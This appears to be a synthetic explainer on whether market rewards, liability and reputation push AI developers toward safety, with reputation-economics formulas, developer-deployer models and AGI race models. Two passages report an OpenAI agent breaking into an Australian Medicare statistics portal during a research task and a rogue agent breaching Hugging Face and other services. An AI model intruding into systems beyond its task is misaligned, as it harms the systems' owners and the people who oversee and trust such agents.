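# Whether market rewards give AI developers corrective feedback on safety and social harm

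## How harm to others could become a cost to an AI developer

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train and sell general-purpose AI models. Customers reward them with subscriptions and fees, and investors reward them with capital. The developers' models can also do harm by giving dangerous advice, helping a criminal, or breaking into a computer system that nobody asked them to touch. Corrective feedback is a cost or loss of reward that follows from harm a company causes and leads it to reduce that harm. It is an open question whether AI developers' market rewards fall when their models do harm and, if so, whether the loss makes the companies safer.

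Ordinary commerce gives some reason to expect that harming people will cost an AI developer money. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning, for example, loses business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the standard argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers can tell how safe a product is, and prefer safer ones, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. Its maker also risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and new regulation. They doubted that this would be enough for AI, because buyers cannot inspect a complex model, developers may misjudge their own systems, and much of the harm is likely to fall on people who never bought anything.

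A product can earn a company more money because it is useful, while also harming strangers. For example, an image generator that will draw whatever a subscriber describes is worth more to subscribers, including one who wants a sexual picture of a classmate. That subscriber pays the same fee as the others, so the company's revenue doesn't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

### From harm to changed conduct

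For harm to lead the company that caused it to correct itself, someone must notice the harm, someone must trace it to the company, the company must pay for it, and the company must then change its conduct. If any of these steps fails, the process stops.

The process that turns harm to others into a cost for the developer can fail to start, because some of the gravest risks from AI have so far produced no victims for anyone to react to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers tested new models and could not exclude that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons. The developers added safeguards before release because of these test results, not because they had lost customers or money. A developer that skipped the safeguards might have sold its model just as well that year.

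Harm can also go unnoticed for a while. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign of access to patient records, so the damage may have been slight. But OpenAI first disclosed the breach outside the company 83 days after it happened, and had found it through its own search.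 A developer that never reviews its old logs would find fewer breaches to report, so penalties that depend on such reports could reward developers for not looking.

Harm can become a cost to a developer only if someone can trace it to that developer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system but could not name the model behind it. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. About a week later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, reported that the same agent had got into more than one company. For the five days between the two disclosures, the public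 knew about the harm but not which developer was responsible. That gap was short, but it could have been permanent if the attacker had been running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run privately, which Hugging Face had considered possible.

A developer may pay nothing for a harm that everyone can see and trace. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, because the company spends less to make the product than the product costs society. The law may not correct this, because responsibility is spread over the developer, the users, and the deployers (companies that buy access to a developer's model and build a product on it). Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules can handle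 that.

Finally, a company can pay for the harm its product causes without changing the product. Imagine a developer that pays $5 million to settle a lawsuit over its chatbot's medical advice. The victim gets some compensation, but retraining the chatbot would cost $20 million, so the developer leaves it unchanged and it gives the next user the same advice. It is hard to say how often real companies do this, even outside AI. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, note that little research has looked at what firms do after their reputations are damaged.

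### The expected cost of causing harm

A short formula captures most of this chain:

C = d × a × (L + R)

C is the cost a company can expect when its product does harm. The chance that someone notices the harm is d, and a is the chance that someone who has noticed it traces it to the company. These two chances are multiplied because the company bears a cost only if the harm is both noticed and traced to it. L is the legal penalty: fines, damages, settlements and ordered clean-up costs. R is the reputational loss, which is the value a company loses when the people it deals with offer it worse terms after misconduct.

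As a hypothetical example, suppose a model will do $100 million of harm unless its developer spends $30 million on a precaution that prevents it. Let d be 0.5 and a be 0.4, so that the developer faces a bill in one case out of five, and let the bill, L + R, be $50 million. The developer's expected cost is then C = 0.5 × 0.4 × $50 million = $10 million. Society would gain from the precaution, which prevents $100 million of harm for $30 million. But the developer would be spending $30 million to avoid an expected cost of $10 million, so it will decline if it cares only about profit.

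The decision changes if the chances or the bill change:

| Invented case | d | a | L + R | C | Does the $30 million precaution pay for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Notice and tracing are certain | 1 | 1 | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Bill three times as large | 0.5 | 0.4 | $150 million | $30 million | Breaks even |
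| Bill ten times as large | 0.5 | 0.4 | $500 million | $100 million | Yes, and C equals the harm |

Better detection can therefore substitute for a larger penalty. In the second case the developer still pays for only half of the harm it does, but that is enough to make this precaution worth buying.

The $500 million in the bottom row comes from a rule in the economics of law. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models an injurer who spends x on care and causes an accident of harm h with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best choice for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. An injurer who must pay h after every accident minimizes the same sum and so chooses the same x. If the injurer pays only with probability q, because the harm is hard to trace or victims do not sue, it minimizes x + p(x)qh instead and takes less care. Damages of h divided by q restore the original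 incentive. Here q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and $100 million divided by 0.2 is $500 million. Shavell's rule concerns damages that a court awards, whereas reputational loss can supply part of the total in the formula above. The rule also assumes that the company can pay, which is false when the harm exceeds its assets.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats the harm as certain if the developer does nothing. If the chance of harm were 50%, the precaution would save society an expected $50 million and the developer an expected $5 million, so the mismatch would remain.

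More seriously, the four quantities affect one another. Court cases reveal what top managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped the harm, as a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) points out, and outsiders use that information when they decide how to treat the company. So a lawsuit can raise R as well as L, and a quiet settlement may hold R down. The company also has some control over d and a through the records it keeps and what it publishes. Shavell gives the example of a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. Because the firm has lowered its own chance of having to pay, he argues, it should owe more than the harm when it is caught.

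### Who can impose the cost, and for whom

Customers can cancel or insist on a lower price. Investors can sell their shares or demand a higher return, employees can leave, and insurers can raise premiums or refuse to cover certain harms. When misconduct causes these losses, they count as reputational loss in the formula. The legal penalty covers damages awarded by courts, as well as government fines and cleanup orders. Askell and colleagues sort the outside pressures into market forces, liability law and regulation. They add that a company's leaders and staff often care about its effects on others, which will usually push towards safety.

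Customers, investors, employees and insurers are counterparties, meaning that they do business with the company and can change the terms or leave. A third party has no dealings with the company but is harmed by its product. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars whose brakes might have taken longer to stop them. The driver is a counterparty who, after surviving a brake failure, can buy the next car from another manufacturer. If the car hits a pedestrian, that person is a third party and has no purchase to withhold. The pedestrian's injury is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

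Harm to the pedestrian can still cost the manufacturer money in two indirect ways. The pedestrian can sue, or drivers or investors can take their money elsewhere if they care enough about pedestrians. The second is important but uncertain, because people who readily punish a company for cheating them may not do so when the victim is a stranger.

Askell and colleagues expected harm to third parties to be common with AI. A biased program that scores defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the accused than the institution that bought it. Other harms are even harder to hold anyone responsible for. If AI-made content reduces people's trust in what they read online, the damage is spread over a whole population and comes from many systems. People not yet born cannot penalise a company at all. A victim can also be a business partner of the developer, though. SANS Internet Storm Center describes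 Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, as a partner of OpenAI. Unlike most bystanders, Hugging Face could therefore reconsider its dealings with the developer.

### Absent, late and perverse signals

Harmful conduct can continue, and revenue can keep growing, for different reasons. Sometimes the developer gets no signal because nobody notices the harm or nobody can trace it. In that case d × a is close to zero, so even an enormous nominal penalty adds little to C. Better monitoring and disclosure would then help more than higher fines.

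Feedback sometimes arrives late. A court judgment three years after an injury may concern a model that the developer has long since replaced. The developer can still learn from the judgment if its next model fails in a similar way and the first failure was not so severe that it ruled out another attempt. Askell and colleagues thought that market reactions and liability might do little if AI advanced suddenly, because the leading company could gain a very large advantage before any feedback reached it.

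Sometimes the market promptly rewards harmful conduct. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that holds back a model for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. In the invented example, suppose the $30 million precaution also delays the release and loses the developer $20 million in profit. The precaution then costs $50 million, and L + R would have to reach $250 million for the developer to break even. Much of any penalty would only offset the profit from releasing sooner.

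### What each kind of evidence can show

No one method observes the whole chain from harm to changed conduct. Economic models show which conditions would lead a profit-seeking company to invest in safety, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments can establish what users and audiences reward when the pleasing answer differs from the safe one, though participants usually have little at stake. Event studies use a company's share price around the date of a piece of news to estimate how the news affected the company's value. They come close to measuring L + R as investors foresee it, but they miss harms that never became news and companies whose shares do not trade. Surveys and company finances can be used to compare what customers and investors say about safety with how they spend their money, but it is hard to tell from either why they bought or invested. Incident histories record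 what a developer changed after harm became public, but researchers have to infer what it would have changed anyway. Court and insurance records show who paid, but only for harms that someone noticed, traced and pursued. Records of corporate control and political spending help show whether the people in charge would feel a loss at all and whether they have the means to change the rules that impose it, though having those means does not prove that they use them.

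## Economic models of product safety and reputation

A company can have a reason to make a safe product even when no court or regulator can force it to. In the standard economic account, customers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, and the company keeps the product safe to keep earning that margin. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the margin is large enough to have this effect.

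Klein and Leffler consider buyers who cannot judge a product until they have paid for it and can punish a dishonest seller only by no longer buying from it. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing beyond its costs. It therefore loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by passing off a cheap version as the good one. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for anything better than the cheap version. A price above the cost of making the good product solves the problem, because an honest seller then earns a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money", on every future sale and would lose those premiums by cheating.

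Carl Shapiro reduced the condition to one line in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and published the argument as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A seller stays honest if

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Here p is the price, c is the cost of making the promised quality, c₀ is the cost of the worst version the seller could pass off as the real thing, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers need to discover the cheating. A seller that cheats earns p − c₀ once and then closes. A seller that stays honest earns p − c now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays if the second sum is at least as large as the first, and rearranging gives the line above.

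Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI subscription costs the developer $100 a year per customer to provide with thorough safety testing and $60 without it. Customers find out after a year which kind they bought, and the interest rate is 10%. For thorough testing to be at least as profitable as skipping it, the price must be at least $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $104. At that price, a developer that skips the testing makes $44 per customer in the first year and then loses its customers. A developer that tests thoroughly makes $4 per customer in the first year and every year after, which is also worth $44 today.

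The $4 premium compensates the seller for a loss in its first year. Shapiro assumes that buyers give a newcomer no credit for quality it hasn't proven, so the newcomer must first sell its carefully made product for $60, at a loss of $40. The later premium is a 10% return on that loss.

The premium is small here because customers learn the truth quickly and the developer expects to stay in business. Other assumptions change it a good deal:

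| Invented case | Premium | Lowest price that keeps the developer honest |
|---|---|---|
| Customers learn the truth after one year | $4 | $104 |
| Customers learn the truth after five years | $24 | $124 |
| Customers have a one-in-five chance each year of learning the truth | $20 | $120 |
| The developer has an even chance each year of closing | $48 | $148 |
| The law bans any version that costs less than $80 to make | $2 | $102 |

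The closure case treats the risk of closing as extra interest, and the other rows follow from Shapiro's extensions. He mentions safety features as an example of what buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. He also shows that a legal minimum standard leaves less to gain from cheating, so customers need to pay less for quality above the minimum. Regulation and reputation can therefore support each other.

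Even when some price would keep the developer honest, customers may not think the careful version is worth that price, in which case companies sell only the careless version.

### How well AI fits the conditions

Askell and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not test it with sales or spending figures. They concluded that AI developers face the same incentives as other companies, but that these incentives appear to be weaker. The reputation models help to explain where the weakness lies, because in them a premium gives a seller reason to maintain quality only if customers learn about quality, buy repeatedly and suffer from poor quality themselves, and if the seller cares about sales several years away.

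Askell and colleagues point out that customers are no better at judging the safety of a complex model than that of aviation software. Customers can wait for failures and learn from them, but that is a bad way to discover irreversible ones. Some flaws do surface quickly. For example, users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But to compare developers, customers need more than scattered reports of failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that outsiders had done little to check whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, partly because there were no standardised external audits.

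Reputation still rewards quality when buyers are poorly informed, but less effectively. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who cannot fully judge a product even after using it. In his model, better sellers still end up with more customers, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all set it below the level that fully informed buyers would get.

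AI companies fit the condition of repeat business much better. Many subscribers pay by the month and many deployers pay by use, so a dissatisfied customer can leave soon after discovering a problem. A deployer that has built its software around one model has a harder time leaving, and Askell and colleagues count such switching costs among the possible rewards of reaching the market first. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who made the product. A traveller who gets bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on. If buyers cannot tell sellers apart, one seller's poor quality reduces future sales for the whole industry, and that seller bears only part of the loss.

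The condition that harm falls on buyers doesn't hold for many of the harms that matter most. In the inequality, customers pay the premium because they want the better product. If a precaution protects only strangers, a purely self-interested customer will pay nothing for it, however well informed. Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as an example. A company might prefer to build a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but if it isn't liable for such misuse, the safeguards may cost more than they bring in. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology for this reason. Stock-price studies can estimate how much value companies lose when they harm strangers.

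Whether AI developers look far enough ahead is harder to judge. Klein and Leffler show that the arrangement fails if the final date is known. The seller has no later sales to lose in the last period, so it cheats then. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality in that period. That leaves the seller no reason to keep quality up in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date need not cause this collapse, but a high risk of closing still raises the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to worry about AI startups, because their owners and managers probably feel pressure to survive, despite high valuations, as well as to dominate the market.

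Klein and Leffler note, however, that a company with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future business to lose. The same should hold for an AI developer whose sales are rising fast, unless it expects the kind of sudden lead that worried Askell and colleagues. In a reputation model, such a lead would be much like a known last period, because later sales would no longer matter to the developer.

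The temptation to cheat also depends on how much a developer saves by being careless, which is c − c₀ in the inequality. Askell and colleagues list what care can cost: data collection, testing, research on social effects, slower products, and lucrative products the company decides not to build. Delay may be the largest of these costs if being first is valuable. They note that being first may not be valuable, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and from a better-understood market. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed as well, do not all cut corners on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make failure expensive in that industry.

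### One developer and several competing deployers

In the reputation models a company sells its own product to the people who use it. An AI model often reaches the public through a deployer, so two companies can each spend money on the safety of one product, and each would rather the other did. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed such a market. One developer supplies a model to several competing deployers, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The companies act in four stages:

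1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each deployer negotiates with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards, because at each stage a company takes into account what the others will do next. Safety enters through the deployer's cost of producing one unit:

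c = a + b/n^β

The first term, a, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents that more safety data could prevent, where b is that cost before extra training, n is the amount of data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces the cost. If b is $10 and β is 0.5, preventable accidents cost $1 per unit with 100 examples and 50 cents with 400, so halving the cost takes four times as much data. Both companies contribute to n. A deployer's examples count in full because they come from its own line of work. The developer's examples count for less because they are less relevant, but they improve the model for every deployer.

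A deployer keeps adding data until the next example would cost more than it saves, which sets its target for the total, n. The deployer supplies whatever part of that target the developer has not, and adds nothing if the developer has already reached it.

Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although they have only moved between companies in the same industry. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 0.5, the formulas give a target about 1.8 times the one that would maximise combined profit.

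Combined profit is a low standard, though. In the same example, the target is still slightly below the level that would be best for the companies and their customers together. Deployers exceed that higher level only when competition is intense, and even this measure of joint benefit leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. More competition also does not always mean more safety. Additional rivals reduce each deployer's sales, so it saves less by preventing accidents, and its target falls.

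In the main version of the model, the developer pays nothing when an accident happens and gains from safety only because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model. It has already spent money on data by the time they negotiate, and it gets only part of the value that the data created. For example, a developer might charge a flat subscription, capture half of the gain, and have data that transfer to the deployers' tasks with an exponent of 0.5, so that 10,000 of its examples are worth 100 of a deployer's own. According to the formulas, it would then collect a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry, as long as the deployers are still adding data themselves. The deployers would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

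The effect of this shortfall on safety depends on whether deployers collect their own data. If they do, they make up for the shortfall, and the main loss is money, because five companies separately collect data that one company could have supplied to all of them. If the developer's model is already good enough that deployers have stopped collecting data, the developer alone determines how safe the product is, and spending too little leads to more accidents.

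Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. The analysis excludes catastrophic harm and any race to release first, though other economists have modelled such races separately. Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike, that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful, and that AI doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several developers and argues that competition among them would lower the fees and leave safety investment unchanged.

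A more basic limit is that b includes only accidents that cost a deployer money, so it leaves out harm that nobody notices or traces. In the starting case of the earlier invented example, a company paid for one harm in five. If these deployers also paid for only one accident in five, b would be a fifth of what it would be if they paid for every accident, and with β = 0.5 their target would fall to about a third.

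Tsoy finds that the effect of making a developer liable for accidents depends on whether the liability is new. If a law only shifts part of the existing liability from the deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same. Additional liability encourages safety investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it can't, the additional liability mainly reduces everyone's profits, and safety investment can fall as well.

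### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety investment, although a very strict one can drive companies out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), by contrast, finds that weak regulation can reduce safety. As in Tsoy's model, a developer invests first and a deployer then improves the product. But the two companies agree how to share the revenue before either invests, and the cost of an improvement rises with its square, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

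In their simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety. If the two companies share it equally, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Developer's contribution to safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

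The rule in the second row backfires even though it requires only slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Without a rule, a developer that cuts its contribution gets a worse final product and less revenue. With the rule, it can contribute nothing and leave the deployer to do all the work of reaching 0.49, which the deployer accepts because it still makes a tiny profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the deployer alone will backfire like this.

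A rule that applies to both companies can have the opposite effect. In the third row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. A promise alone would not have achieved this, because the deployer moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the quadratic costs, and to the fact that Laufer and colleagues did not model competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, each additional example costs a deployer the same, so the deployer tops up the product to its target whatever the developer does, and a rule below that target changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a deployer without a rule adds the same amount to whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer carries through to the final product. This restrains the developer,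 and a weak rule removes the restraint. The timing of payment also matters, because Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing and gets less if it has underinvested and left the deployers more to do, whereas the developer in the other model keeps the share it agreed beforehand.

Which model is closer to reality probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can cheaply teach its chatbot the rules for cancelling a booking, but it would have much more trouble removing an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The assumption of steeply rising costs seems more realistic for faults of the second kind, which would make a rule aimed only at deployers risky.

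### The same costs, read in two ways

Training a leading model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* gives this cost structure as a reason to expect too little investment in safety. The leader in such a market can win most of the customers, so a developer that gets ahead by skipping tests may gain far more than the tests would have cost. The report compares this to early commercial aviation, when airlines with high fixed costs and thin margins sometimes neglected safety to keep fares competitive.

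Klein and Leffler's argument suggests that the same costs could also encourage safety. When a company spends money it cannot recover by selling its assets, it earns that money back only if customers keep buying, which gives it a reason to maintain quality. Their examples include advertising, luxurious shops and specialised equipment, and the cost of training a model seems to qualify too. Rogerson likewise found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. But this incentive protects people only if customers leave because a model is unsafe. If they leave mainly because a rival's model is more capable, the developer protects its investment by moving faster.

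According to the 2025 report, much of the harm from AI may also fall on society, long after the decision that caused it, as with pollution and tobacco. A developer that important industries depend on may take more risks because it expects the government to rescue it, although the report describes the evidence for this as mixed. The report also acknowledges the argument that a company releasing risky models could lose its users' trust over the long run, and that this might outweigh the short-term pressure to cut corners.

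These arguments rest on theory and on other industries. The 2025 report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that gap appears to be at least partly open still. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported only that others had argued that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management. They still listed as evidence gaps how far companies keep their voluntary safety commitments and what stops them from doing so. Tsoy's paper assumes its cost curves and has no data on what any developer or deployer spends.

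## Economic models of AI races and catastrophic harm

Reputation protects people when a careless company stays in business but loses customers. A catastrophe could remove that protection because the company may be unable to pay for the harm, its rivals may suffer as much as it does, and it may have no later sales to lose. Several economic models from 2025 and 2026 address these problems, but their results differ on whether greater danger makes companies slow down.

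### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes, so liability beyond its assets doesn't deter it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's conclusion that a company in this position has little incentive to prevent such a harm if prevention costs it something now.

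Baker replies that the incentive is too small but still considerable. Baker calculates that if the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million. The company can't lose more than it is worth, and Baker lowers the limit to $400 billion because much of a company's value is goodwill, which would disappear before the claims reached the full amount. The company's expected loss is therefore $40 million. If the attack did $50 trillion of damage, society's expected harm would rise to $5 billion, but the company's expected loss would still be $40 million.

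The gap in spending is smaller than the gap in losses because the first precautions usually reduce the risk most. In Baker's example, the company would spend about $13 million on prevention, while society would benefit from spending of about $35 million. By spending less, the company leaves more than $100 million of expected harm in place.

This limit applies to reputational loss as well as to legal penalties, since customers can't take away more than all of a company's business. It also undermines Shavell's remedy of raising damages when a company is unlikely to be caught. If investigators had only a one-in-five chance of tracing the attack to the company, its expected loss would fall from $40 million to $8 million, and higher damages couldn't raise it. Better tracing could raise the expected loss, but only to $40 million.

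Ball's argument applies even if a company has no rivals to race, but it assumes that the people in charge care only about the company's money. A catastrophe could also kill them and their families, a loss that bankruptcy would not limit. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why even this may not stop them. One person can gain more from building the system than they lose from a small added risk of extinction, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future. If somebody else would build it anyway, holding back prevents little of the danger.

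### Why more competitors can mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

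The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. When there are fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving it.

An invented example, with its own formulas rather than theirs, behaves in the same way. Each firm has resources R and spends a share x of them on speed, which gives it a chance of about xR per year of reaching AGI. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability x. If it doesn't, the winner earns W. A catastrophe costs every firm D, whoever caused it. With interest rate r, the expected payoff of firm i in today's money is

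Uᵢ = R [xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)W − D Σxⱼ²] / (r + R Σxⱼ)

The sums run over all firms, including firm i. The first term in the square brackets is the prize, which firm i gets only if it finishes first with a safe system. The second is the harm from any firm's unsafe system. The denominator accounts for how long everyone has to wait.

Let W be $200 billion, D $100 billion and r 10%. The firms divide equally a pool of resources that would produce AGI in a year, on average, if all of it went into speed. Each firm then chooses the share that is best for itself, given what the others choose:

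| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | $147 billion |
| 2 | 28% | $44 billion |
| 3 | 32% | $14 billion |
| 4 | 33% | $0 |
| 5 | 34% | −$8 billion |
| 10 | 36% | −$24 billion |

The gain reaches zero when the number of firms is 2 + W/D, which is four here. With ten firms, each expects to lose from AGI's arrival, counting its chance of winning and the harm it will suffer if any system fails. It keeps racing because it expects to lose $19 billion in today's money if it races and $28 billion if it spends nothing on speed while the other nine carry on. Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, saying that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

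### Extra resources and common rules

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner. It lowers the chance of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than a critical number and raises it when there are more. In the invented example, ten times the resources lower the chance from 28% to 25% with two firms and raise it from 36% to 37% with ten.

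Impatience explains this, at least in the example. Two firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, which gives them one reason to choose speed. If ample resources will bring it soon anyway, they can choose more safety. Ten firms that expect to lose have a reason to hold back, because delay postpones the loss, but ample resources shorten any delay and so weaken that reason. A tax on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

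As in the model of Laufer and colleagues, a rule that binds every firm can make them all better off. If the rule limited each of the ten firms to spending 5% on speed, each would expect to gain about $5 billion instead of losing $19 billion. But a firm that secretly spent 30% while the others kept to 5% would expect to gain about $18 billion, so the rule would need enforcement. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that companies' calls for regulation therefore may not be purely public-spirited.

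The finding that more firms mean more risk is less secure than the finding that competition is dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional players make the group less reckless.

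*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The race covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the intensity of competition so that the developers would choose that pace. The calculation shows how much they would gain by coordinating if the scenario were right, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the real race is.

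The benefit of a slower pace also depends on safety research making progress. Without that progress, slowing down would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous systems.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

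The two papers differ more on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match the slowdown, and with a different kind of prize, their response may not help at all. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model each signatory gains as much from speeding up as before.

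### A catastrophe too large to matter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a stranger conclusion: making the catastrophe worse doesn't delay deployment at all. The model has two risk-neutral players, which Tan usually describes as countries, although the argument would apply equally to two companies. Each must decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the player that comes second gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their payoffs are

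Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between the two roles. A player does better by leading than following when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], but the leader expects to profit from deployment only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a player there deploys despite expecting a loss.

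Suppose, as an invented example, that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing:

| Value of AGI at which ... | Catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion | Catastrophe costs each player $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| leading beats following | $125 billion | $125 billion |
| deployment pays for the leader | $375 billion | $625 billion |
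| deployment pays for both players together | $625 billion | $1,125 billion |

If AGI is worth $250 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $100 billion and the follower $200 billion, so both would rather lead. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe leaves the trigger at $125 billion and widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. When the follower gets nothing, the formulas produce such a range whenever D is above zero. Tan states a stricter condition, but it doesn't follow from the formulas.

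Concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by $100 billion, which in this example covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the players most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust their own systems more than their rivals'.

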